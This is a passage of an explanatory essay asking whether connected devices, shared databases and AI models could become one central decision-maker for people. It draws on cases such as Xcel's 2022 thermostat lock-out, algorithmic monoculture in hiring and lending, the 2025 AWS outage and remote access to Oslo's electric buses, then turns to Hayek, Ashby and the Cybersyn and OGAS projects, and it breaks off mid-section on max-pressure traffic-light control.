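# Could a network of software and sensors become a central system that decides for people?

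## What would it mean for a network to decide for people?

Governments and companies now use connected machines to make many decisions about people. Cameras read number plates, meters report electricity use, and software compares the readings with stored records, then issues a fine, sets a price or stops a payment. A decision about a person is automated when software makes it without a human judging the individual case. Some political theorists use "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Most of these automated systems developed separately for different purposes, but they increasingly exchange data. This raises the questions of whether they could come to work as one central decision-maker, who would control it, and how the people affected could refuse or contest its decisions.

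### A locked thermostat

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, with temperatures around Denver in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado. All had joined AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that pays customers $100 for enrolling and $25 a year after that to let the company adjust their air conditioning when demand is high. In *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, the local television station Denver7 reported that Xcel had confirmed the lock lasted "for hours". Tony Talarico, who was trying to cool his partner's house, found the thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, said this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers had been unable to override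 the company's adjustments. He attributed the emergency to an unexpected outage in Pueblo on top of hot weather and heavy use of air conditioners.

The equipment is ordinary. A sensor is a device that turns something in the world into data; a thermostat's sensor measures room temperature. An actuator is a device or procedure that carries out a decision, here the switch that turns the air conditioner on and off. Everyday objects with sensors or actuators and an internet connection make up the Internet of Things. Much of the software that directs them runs in the cloud, on a company's remote computers. According to the general terms for such programmes from Google, which makes the Nest thermostat, the utility notifies Google of an event, Google's servers notify the thermostat, and the thermostat changes its target temperature without the householder doing anything. Nest devices joined the Colorado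 programme only in the third quarter of 2022, according to Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update*, and accounted for just over 1,000 of that year's new sign-ups. Most of the locked thermostats therefore came from other makers, though they presumably received their instructions in much the same way.

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. AC Rewards has two, one inside the other. In the small loop, the thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the target, switches the air conditioner on or off and measures again. In the large loop, the company compares demand on the grid with supply, raises the target in thousands of homes and watches demand fall. An override is a person's practical power to stop or change what a system has decided. Householders can normally override the large loop in their own homes by turning the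 dial back, but on 30 August turning the dial had no effect.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and distinguishes the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them. By this distinction, Xcel, rather than the network, decided how warm the Colorado homes would be. The servers and thermostats were Xcel's system, and they applied one company decision to 22,000 homes without anyone looking at any individual home. The paper also treats control as relative to a person or group and to a level. The same action let Xcel keep control of the load on its grid and took control of the living room temperature away from the people at home.

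### The world-sized robot

In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), the security technologist Bruce Schneier gave the best-known description of such a network as a single thing. He compared the internet's sensors to eyes and ears, its actuators to hands and feet, and the software between them to a brain. The classical definition of a robot is a machine that senses, thinks and acts, so he argued that people were building a robot the size of the world without noticing.

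Schneier describes a robot with a brain, but he does not mean a central decision-maker. He writes in the same essay that the robot "won't have a single mind" and that large corporations and governments will control parts of it, while private individuals will control small parts. "It is not centrally controlled," he said at a security conference a year later, adding that it had no singular goal, according to IBTimes UK's *Bruce Schneier on dangers of IoT* (2017). He called it an emergent property of the internet, meaning a pattern that arises from many parts acting together without anyone designing the whole.

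In 2023 Schneier returned to the subject in a short essay because the "thinking" part had changed. Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can use systems built for people, and he expected engineers to connect them to sensors and actuators. His example is a thermostat that would adjust the heating to who is in which room and where they are likely to go next, and bargain with the power company over rates. Such software is now usually called an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools.

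The essay's most useful remark is about ownership. Schneier writes that if "massive, decentralized AIs run everything", it matters a lot who controls them, and he compares the situation to one in which all the executive assistants or lawyers in an industry work for the same agency. The assistants would sit in different offices and serve different clients, so the industry would appear to have no centre, yet the agency could give them all the same instruction at once. A network can likewise look decentralized and still be controlled by one party. Schneier offers this as a forecast and an analogy, and it doesn't establish how likely such an agency is. But it shows that his 2017 statement and his 2023 worry are compatible, because the first is about the internet as a whole and the second is about whoever supplies the software in the middle.

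### Connection is not centralisation

Two devices are connected if they can exchange data. Centralisation means bringing data, decision rights or the means of execution under one controller. A decision right is the recognised power to settle a matter, even if another person or a machine prepares the decision.

In 2020 the consultancy Guidehouse held focus groups with Xcel customers who owned a suitable Wi-Fi thermostat but had not joined AC Rewards; its evaluation appears with Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). Their thermostats were online, like those of enrolled customers, but they had not given Xcel permission to adjust them. Customers who enrol let Xcel make that decision during certain hours in return for a fee, and they can do so without installing a new device.

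Different bodies can also hold the data, make the decisions and carry them out. A national statistics office may hold records on every household without deciding anything about them. A parliament can set a national speed limit while hundreds of local police forces measure speeds and issue fines. Commands to Nest thermostats go through a single company, Google, but each utility decides when to call an event. Each of these arrangements has a central element, but none amounts to a central decision-maker.

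Published definitions tend to combine control over a system with how much it connects. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems and finds risks in centralised and fragmented ones alike, measures system centralisation by how far executive authorities control or influence the system and how many inputs and data sources it connects. This definition usefully allows for degrees and counts influence as well as formal ownership. But the two measures can vary independently, since a ministry might fully control a system with a single camera. A definition built around executive authorities also fits a private utility badly.

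*Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a Binary Stream System-Designation Approach* (2024) offers a simpler, competing definition. It classes an AI system as centralised if one creator owns or controls it, and decentralised if at least two independent creators with different incentives do, regardless of what the system connects. AC Rewards depends on a utility and several thermostat makers with businesses of their own, so it would probably count as decentralised. It would also score low under Sania and colleagues' definition, because it has few inputs and no executive authority in charge. Yet 22,000 customers could not turn down their thermostats. Both definitions classify a system as a whole, but the lock-out depended on who had the right to make one particular decision that afternoon.

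### Four degrees of delegation

A person can hand over a decision to a system to varying degrees, and four are enough for most purposes. The system may inform the person, recommend a choice, decide unless the person vetoes, or decide alone.

A thermostat that displays the temperature and the current price of electricity informs its user. Xcel also makes recommendations, texting customers on hot days to ask them to use less power between 4 and 8 p.m. In Denver7's *Xcel Energy asks customers in Colorado to cut back power use*, the spokeswoman of an energy charity stresses that these are requests, not demands. That is true, but a customer who ignores the request pays the higher rate for those hours, and attaching a price to a recommendation moves it some way towards the next degree.

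TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program* describes a pilot programme in which the Wisconsin utility decides unless the customer vetoes. The company may shift a thermostat by up to 4°F for no more than four hours, and customers may undo the change at any time without penalty. When Rosana Hernandez, a customer in Milwaukee County, tried to undo a change, her thermostat displayed a warning that she could lose her rewards. She left it alone, and about twenty minutes later the reading was 83°F (28°C). The company's spokesman says that she would have lost nothing, so an apparently mistaken message stopped her from using her veto.

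A veto is also of little use to people who don't know there is anything to veto. In Guidehouse's surveys after three AC Rewards events in 2020, about 20 per cent of respondents said they had opted out, compared with 44 per cent of those who were aware of the event. Awareness may not explain the whole gap, since people who felt too warm were more likely both to notice the event and to end it. Still, advance notice came only through the thermostat's app, few respondents remembered getting it, and many learned of an event from the thermostat itself or from the heat.

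The lock of August 2022 belongs to the fourth degree. AC Rewards had run at the third degree for six years and moved to the fourth for one afternoon. The terms allowed this, since customers could opt out at any time except in rare system emergencies, as WPXI (2022) reports from another Denver station. Romine insisted that people had chosen to take part, and they had, but Talarico said he had no idea that the company could lock him out. The marketing probably did not help. A year before the lock, Guidehouse had advised Xcel to "promote customer control of devices" and to explain more clearly when and why events happen. On its current sign-up page, EnergyHub promises "complete control" and the freedom to leave any event at any time, without mentioning emergencies. In a later video, a Colorado woman describes a thermostat message forbidding her to lower the temperature because the regional grid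 was under stress, though The Daily Dot says in *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* that it could not verify her account. People who join such a programme do consent, but their consent covers less than it seems to when the description leaves out the emergencies in which they cannot opt out.

### Five tests for a central decision-maker

The degrees of delegation measure how far one decision has left a person's hands. They do not measure how much of a life the decisions cover, or how many people one controller reaches. Five questions do that, and they apply equally to a thermostat programme, a welfare office or a police database:

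1. Does one controller see across several areas of life, such as work, health and travel?
2. Does that controller link the records to one person?
3. Does it set the rule for everyone?
4. Does it also carry out the decision?
5. Is the person unable to leave or to override?

If every answer is yes, the system would decide for people in the full sense. Most answers are a matter of degree, and they can vary widely from one question to the next, as they do for the thermostats.

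AC Rewards falls far short of the first test, because the company used it to manage air conditioning and couldn't see anyone's job or medical history through it. It partly passes the second. Data linkage means joining records from separate databases that are taken to concern the same person, and Google's terms require the holder of the utility account to have an active Google or Nest account linked to the thermostat. This connects two companies' records, but those records describe an account, while the decision affects everyone in the house, including people who never signed anything.

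Xcel did set a single, blunt rule, but only for customers who had enrolled, who were under 2 per cent of its 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado. The woman in the video complained that opting out should be easier for households with infants or elderly people.

Xcel's control of thermostats meets the fourth test most clearly. A company that sends a letter asking people to use less power depends on them to act, and they may not. Xcel could change the thermostat setting directly, and so smoothly that some customers did not realise anyone had made a decision. Denver7 reported in a follow-up that when Lisa Bledsoe's house in Greeley reached 80°F (27°C) that afternoon, she assumed her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a service call. Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Bledsoe could not challenge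 this decision at the time because she did not know about it.

The answer to the fifth test depends on the time span. For several hours nobody could override. Over a longer period customers could leave the programme, and Guidehouse estimated that about 4 per cent did each year. They could also buy a window unit, which no utility controls. Customers have these options because AC Rewards covers only one appliance and pays people to join. Leaving would be much less useful if the same company also held the records that tenants need for a lease or patients need for treatment, even if the thermostat itself stayed the same.

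## How could separate devices and databases come to act as one decision-maker?

Xcel's instruction reached 22,000 homes at once, but it concerned only their air conditioning. A network could come to decide much more of a person's life in four steps:

1. A common identifier links the records that concern one person.
2. A shared platform gathers those records, or lets one party search them where they are.
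3. Several agencies or firms apply one rule or one model to them.
4. Remote commands carry out the result.

Different parties can take these steps for different reasons, years apart and in any order.

### From a shared number to a shared rule

Suppose a tax office, a hospital and a letting agency each keep a file on the same woman. If each uses its own customer number, anyone who wants to combine the files has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. If all three record her national identity number, a computer can find the matching files in a moment. Private companies often use a phone number or an email address in the same way. Linking the files this easily also means that a mistake in one can spread to the others.

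A platform can search many databases without copying their files into one place, so it matters most who may search and for what purpose. People often build such platforms for practical reasons, such as catching those who claim the same benefit twice. Since 2025, the US government has cited waste and fraud as reasons for linking federal databases.

Once one search covers all the records, running the same test on everyone takes little work. An agency that never used to ask about unpaid fines can start refusing anyone who has one. In the last step, software sends the answer to an actuator, which may be a payment system, a door lock or a car. The refusal then takes effect without a letter or a clerk.

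The hiring platform pymetrics went a long way toward becoming one decision-maker for many employers, though each employer formally made its own decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the platform's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant had a single ID and played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The platform stored the results and reused them if the same person applied for another client's job within 330 days. It scored each applicant with a model trained on people already doing the job, then told the employer whether it recommended the applicant. It built these models for particular clients, but 42 of the models served more than one employer.

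Employers made the final choice of whom to interview, but they typically rejected anyone pymetrics had not recommended. They received an average of 2,404 applications per position and could hardly read them all.

### Five lenders and one model

Decision-makers that share a model can act as one even if they never communicate. Suppose that each of five lenders wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about 1 in 3,000. If all five run the same model on the same data, they all make the same decision, so the probability is 0.2, or 1 in 5.

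The average applicant receives one wrongful rejection in both cases, because five times 0.2 is 1. When lenders decide independently, different applicants are rejected by different lenders, so nearly everyone gets a loan somewhere. With a shared model, every lender rejects the same fifth of applicants, who can't get a loan anywhere.

Real lenders would probably fall in between. Suppose the five make a single shared decision one time in ten and judge independently the other nine. The probability that all of them reject her is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 0.02. That is more than 60 times the probability if they always judged independently, so even a fairly weak link between the lenders' errors makes rejection by all five a realistic possibility.

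Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even when the shared algorithm doesn't suddenly fail. In the paper's model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a single vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including its errors, and the second firm has to hire the next candidate on it. A human evaluator would be less accurate but would give the second firm an independent ranking.

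Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. The proof starts from the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator. Let F be the expected quality of a human evaluator's pick when the firm hires first. Let A be the expected quality of the pick when the firm hires second after a rival that used the algorithm, and H the same after a rival that used a human evaluator. At this accuracy, two firms using the algorithm get F + A in total, while two using human evaluators get F + H, which is larger because a less accurate rival is less likely to have taken the best candidate. If the algorithm is very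 slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but their total is still lower than with human evaluators. The problem disappears if the algorithm ranks nearly everyone correctly.

That result concerns the quality of the people hired. The claim in the lending example, that a shared model shuts more people out, is separate, and Raghavan himself disputes it for hiring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job however the firms rank them. A candidate who comes second at one firm may well get the next firm's job, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a theoretical paper, puts a limit on the loss of overall welfare in its model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there.

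This objection doesn't apply to the lending example because the number of loans isn't fixed. Each lender approves everyone who scores above a threshold, so an independent second opinion adds a loan without taking one from somebody else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that thresholds make exclusion more likely under monoculture, but reply that using them in hiring amounts to assuming extra jobs. Their reply is convincing for jobs and university places, but much weaker for identity checks or for benefits that the law grants to everyone who qualifies.

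It is harder to establish what happens in a real market. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 per cent of people who applied to ten pymetrics positions were recommended for none of them, more than they would expect if the ten verdicts were independent. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and there the assumption of independence predicted the number of complete rejections well.

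The contrast between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The experimenters made the fictitious CVs equally appealing, but real applicants differ. Someone who is a poor fit for one job is often a poor fit for similar ones, so some of the excess would appear even if every employer judged separately. A simulation in the same paper gives a better idea of the scale. The team had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. An applicant would still have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the verdicts had been independent, and most applicants made only one.

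### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Buying models from different companies can reduce the risk of monoculture, but only partly, because those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On a set where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

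The same team simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of them were necessarily rejected unfairly.

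More recent models make fewer mistakes but seem to share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. It gives 1.4 for these three models, so consulting the other two after the first is statistically equivalent to adding less than half of one independent judge.

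Mixing strong and weak models made their judgments more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, freely downloadable models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges on one test rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was slightly less accurate than a vote of the original three, so an agency that cares only about average accuracy has no reason to choose the mixed group.

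Majority voting can even reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer could still lose the vote because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

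Evidence is mixed on how much different models' errors overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 tasks of another kind and found that most models deviated in very similar ways, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. The overlap evidently depends on the task and perhaps on the version of the model. Results from exam questions and forecasts may not hold for loan or benefit decisions, so an agency that wants an independent second opinion would have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

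Shared errors do not by themselves give anyone control. If five lenders license one vendor's model, the vendor can change all five lenders' decisions with a single update. If they instead buy similar models from five vendors, all five may still reject the same applicant, but no one can make them all do so.

### A fault in Virginia

In cloud computing, many devices can depend on the same remote computers, so they can all fail together even if no one has the power to direct them.

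Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had such a failure in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025. It lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The fault was in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. One program draws up plans that list the available servers, and three separate copies of another program carry them out, so that the system can keep working if one copy fails. One copy ran very late and wrote an old plan over a new one. Another copy then deleted the old plan during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for the service in that region. The software couldn't repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

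The three copies ran independently in different places, but they all edited the same entry. This redundancy protected AWS against a broken machine but not against a mistake in what the copies shared. The failure also affected customers elsewhere in the world, who can depend on a central part of a system without knowing it until that part stops. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made the software check their credentials in Virginia.

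Users reported that Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers, both Amazon products, had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Amazon confirmed that the outage had affected its own subsidiaries. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025) reports that Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds overheated or got stuck in an upright position. One owner wrote that his bed was stuck at nine degrees above room temperature and that the company had confirmed it had no offline mode yet, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* explains that even the buttons on the beds need an internet connection. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company had all the beds working by 10 p.m.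 on Monday, according to WDEF's *Amazon Web Services Outage Causes Smart Beds To Overheat And Malfunction*.

Eight Sleep has the power to direct the beds, because its own software sends the settings to each one. Amazon, as the cloud host, has the power to cut off the whole company, but nobody at Amazon had decided how warm any bed should be. The owners depended on both companies, and on the night of the outage neither they nor Eight Sleep could do much about a hot mattress.

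### Who can stop a bus

Many manufacturers have more control over their products because they can change the software after the sale. In the summer of 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. The results appear in EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025).

In Ruter's test, a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL could not receive independent updates over the air. A new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong could, through a Romanian SIM card that also gave Yutong access to the bus's battery and power supply management system. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. A report carried by Fortune (2025) went further, saying the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Ruter described a possible route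 to the power supply and did not claim that anyone had used it to stop a bus. Norway has around 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

Yutong rejects the finding, saying that software cannot manipulate steering, braking or acceleration (electrive, *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*, 2025). This doesn't answer Ruter's point, since anyone who can cut a bus's power can stop it without controlling the brakes. Yutong also says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). These claims about updates contradict Ruter, and settling who is right would require an independent inspection of the update system.

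ScandAsia notes that Yutong legitimately uses this access for maintenance, and a fleet that can receive repairs overnight spends less time in the workshop. But the same connection can also carry a command to stop, and other people may gain control of it. Ruter's experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that lists Yutong as a customer, though the platform's provider has since fixed them. The risk is not limited to one manufacturer. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, makes the same point about any vehicle that receives updates over the air.

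Even if Ruter is right that Yutong could stop the buses, that power would not let Yutong choose their routes. Stopping them could strand passengers, and a threat to do so might give someone leverage over a city. Driverless vehicles would allow more central control. Schneier imagines a central system in the cloud that pilots every car, so that they can, for example, brake in unison. Whoever controlled that system could decide where people went as well as whether they moved.

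### Why control gathers in few hands

Ordinary commercial reasons explain much of this. Data centres and large models cost a great deal to build but comparatively little to offer to one more customer, so big suppliers can undercut small ones. Established suppliers also have data that newcomers lack. When pymetrics trained a model for a new client, for example, it compared the client's employees with random profiles from its own database.

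Customers then find it expensive to leave. A company that builds its services around one host's tools has to rewrite those services, move its data and retrain its staff before it can use another host. Keeping a spare copy elsewhere also costs money every month and is useful only in an emergency. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But a company that sells smart beds may reasonably doubt that its customers will pay for this kind of backup.

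Procurement has the same effect, because buyers rarely have to defend choosing the supplier that everyone else uses. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Governments are now buying general-purpose AI from a similarly short list of suppliers. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, published in May 2026, reports that the UK government has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while the US Defense Department has offered contracts to both companies, as well as to Google and xAI. British officials call their partnerships "collaborations", not "procurement". If that label let a department avoid open competition, an early supplier would be even harder to replace.

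Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem explains why buyers won't necessarily correct this themselves. Each firm in their model chooses sensibly, and the loss appears only when the firms' results are added together. Someone who looks at one contract at a time, as a procurement officer usually does, would never see it.

### What keeps systems apart

The most basic obstacle to linking devices and databases is incompatibility. Databases that record names and addresses differently are hard to combine, and some thermostats accept only their maker's commands. But incompatibility also makes it hard for customers to change suppliers. Common standards make both switching and linking easier, so their effect on centralisation depends on who may use the connection. Matter, a smart-home standard that Amazon, Apple, Google and others launched in 2022, is a fairly good compromise. It lets devices from different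 makers work together over the home's own network, without sending every command through a maker's cloud.

Processing on the device does more to protect the user. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room warm when the internet fails, because its control loop needs no connection. Ruter is trying to recover some of this independence for its buses. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can cut it, or delay updates to inspect them before they reach the bus. Ruter is also developing firewalls that guarantee local control and will set stricter security requirements for future purchases. Its experts warn that the next generation of buses will integrate their systems more closely and be harder to isolate. Even with local processing, a device that accepts automatic updates runs whatever rule the maker sends next, and refusing all updates would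 leave known security holes open.

Law can keep databases separate even when they would be technically easy to join. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts using the data for incompatible ones, though governments can legislate exceptions. Austria also separates records by giving each resident a different identification number for each area of government, such as tax or health. Software derives these numbers from one base number by a calculation that officials cannot reverse, so an official who knows a person's tax number cannot work out their health number. The authority that administers the base numbers can still link them, so the separation depends on legal limits on that authority.

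The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is meant to reduce lock-in. People and companies that use connected products can obtain the data their use generates and have the maker send it to another firm, such as an independent repairer. The largest online platforms, which EU law designates as gatekeepers, may not receive data this way, so the right is less likely to benefit the companies that already hold the most data. Makers must also design products they bring to market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data easily and free of charge. Cloud providers must help customers move to a competitor, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. They may charge only what the move costs them until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the switching rules for custom-made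 services and smaller providers.

These rights should make it cheaper to leave a host or a manufacturer, but they do not give the customer control of the device. The Act does not require a company to sell a bed that works without the company's servers, and a bus operator that has all of its data may still depend on the maker for the next update. The Act also does not address the five lenders, who can store their records on five different clouds and never exchange a file, yet still reject the same applicant because they bought the same model.

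## Can one centre decide well for millions of people?

If one company or ministry had linked records, the power to search them, a common rule and remote commands, it could decide for millions of people, but it might decide badly. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a central authority could run an economy well, and engineers have faced smaller versions of the problem in factories and at road junctions.

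### Knowledge that stays local

The best-known objection to central decision-making comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts a planner would need never exist in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a plant manager knows which machine is standing idle. These facts change from day to day, and the people who know them may never write them down. A central office that works from statistics has to group together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that such decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

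That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied this information. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without having to know why.

This objection is different from the claim that central planning needs too much computation. Hayek grants that if one mind had all the information, including people's preferences and the available means, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". Oskar Lange, one of the socialist economists he was answering, wrote in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. Even if Lange was right, a fast computer doesn't supply the numbers that go into the equations. Xcel could easily have calculated the least unpleasant way to share out the power shortage if each household had told it how much they minded the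 heat.

Hayek would have raised the price of electricity that afternoon and let each household decide. Those who most needed cool air could then have kept it, if they could afford it. But a price measures how much people will pay, so a poor family with a baby might have turned off its air conditioning before a rich family stopped cooling an empty guest room.

The argument can also favour the centre, because the centre has some knowledge that individuals lack. Householders in Denver could not have seen from home that a power source in Pueblo had failed. A good decision needed both Xcel's knowledge of how much load it had to shed and the householders' knowledge of who could bear the heat.

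### Twelve disturbances and three responses

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published a related limit in 1956, called the law of requisite variety. It applies to any regulator, meaning anything meant to keep a result steady, such as a thermostat or a government office. Ashby assumes that if a regulator responds the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ. With D kinds of disturbance and R kinds of response, there must then be at least D / R different outcomes.

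If a regulator has only three responses to 12 kinds of disturbance, it must use at least one response for four or more of them. By the assumption, each of those disturbances leads to a different outcome, so the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below 12 / 3 = 4. It would need at least 12 responses to hold the result to a single outcome, and even 12 would fail if they were the wrong ones.

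The assumption often fails in practice, because one response can deal with many disturbances. Loft insulation keeps a house warm whichever way the wind blows, and a flat-rate pension can prevent poverty among people who have little else in common. Ashby's law therefore doesn't prove that a uniform rule must work badly. It does imply trouble where the same treatment affects people differently, as in Colorado, where the thermostat lock left some homes much hotter than others.

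A central office can handle the variety of people's cases by adding possible responses, sorting people into fewer categories or leaving some decisions to local staff. Software makes it easy to add responses, since a model can produce a different answer for every applicant. This eases Ashby's limit on responses, but the office still faces Hayek's problem of knowledge, because it has to tell cases apart before it can choose the right response to each.

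### Telexes in Santiago

Chile's government tried to build a system on these principles. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970 and brought many companies under state control. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run these companies. Drawing on Ashby, Beer believed that no head office could match the variety of hundreds of factories, so he wanted the factories to handle most of it themselves. The project became known as Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy".

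Cybersyn had four parts. Telex machines, which send typed messages over a line, connected factories to Santiago. A program on a mainframe computer compared figures such as output, energy use and absenteeism with their expected ranges and raised an alert if any figure fell outside its range. A simulator was meant to let officials try out economic policies before adopting them. The fourth part was an operations room with seven chairs facing screens, where officials would review the results and make decisions.

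The alerts went to the factory first. Its managers had a set time to solve the problem, and the alert went to the next level up only if they failed. Beer also wanted workers to help draw the models of their own factories, since they knew how production ran. But the historian Eden Medina has documented that engineers did most of the modelling and often consulted managers rather than workers.

Cybersyn's main test came in October 1972, when striking truck owners threatened the supply of food and fuel. Officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open, where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. The government got through the strike, but it also brought military officers into the cabinet, and the network's effect can't be separated from other factors. Cybersyn ended with the military coup of September 1973. By then engineers had built only a prototype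 of the operations room, which the government had never used to run the economy.

The strike shows that a cheap network can help a government coordinate in an emergency, when speed matters and there are few priorities. Most of that help came from people messaging each other, and very little from statistical software. Cybersyn's record doesn't show whether its alerts would have improved ordinary factory management, because the system was only partly working and ran for less than two years, in an economy already in crisis.

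The equipment also did not guarantee the factories' autonomy. The government could change the rule that alerts went to the factory first, and the same telex lines could carry every figure straight to a minister. During the strike, the government used the lines to coordinate from the centre. A network designed for local control can therefore be used for central control without new cables.

From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, promoted a much larger system for the Soviet Union, a nationwide computer network for managing the economy that was later known by its Russian initials as OGAS. It would have connected a centre in Moscow to about 200 centres in large cities and up to 20,000 in factories and other enterprises. Glushkov argued for it largely on the basis of how much calculation planning required. He warned that if planners kept using paper methods, planning would occupy the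 entire adult population by 1980.

In October 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full network. The finance ministry and the central statistical office had fought over who would control it. Ministries later built separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure mainly to this competition between institutions.

OGAS was never built, so we can't know how well it would have made decisions, though people sometimes cite it as proof that computers cannot plan an economy. It is better evidence about how centralisation happens. Even a one-party state with a planned economy could not get its own ministries to give up their data, because that data was a source of each ministry's power.

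### Junctions that need no centre

Traffic lights are a cleaner test, because engineers can measure queues and agree on what counts as clearing them. Some cities, including Hangzhou with its City Brain platform, have built something like a single computer that receives sensor readings from every road. For one important goal, however, the lights can do as well as any central controller when each junction uses readings only from the roads next to it.

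The method, known as max-pressure control, adapts a technique for sending data through communication networks. In the simplest version, the pressure of a movement through a junction is

pressure = flow rate × (upstream queue − downstream queue)

The flow rate is the number of cars that can pass during a green light. The upstream queue is the number waiting to enter the junction, and the downstream queue is the number already on the road they would enter.

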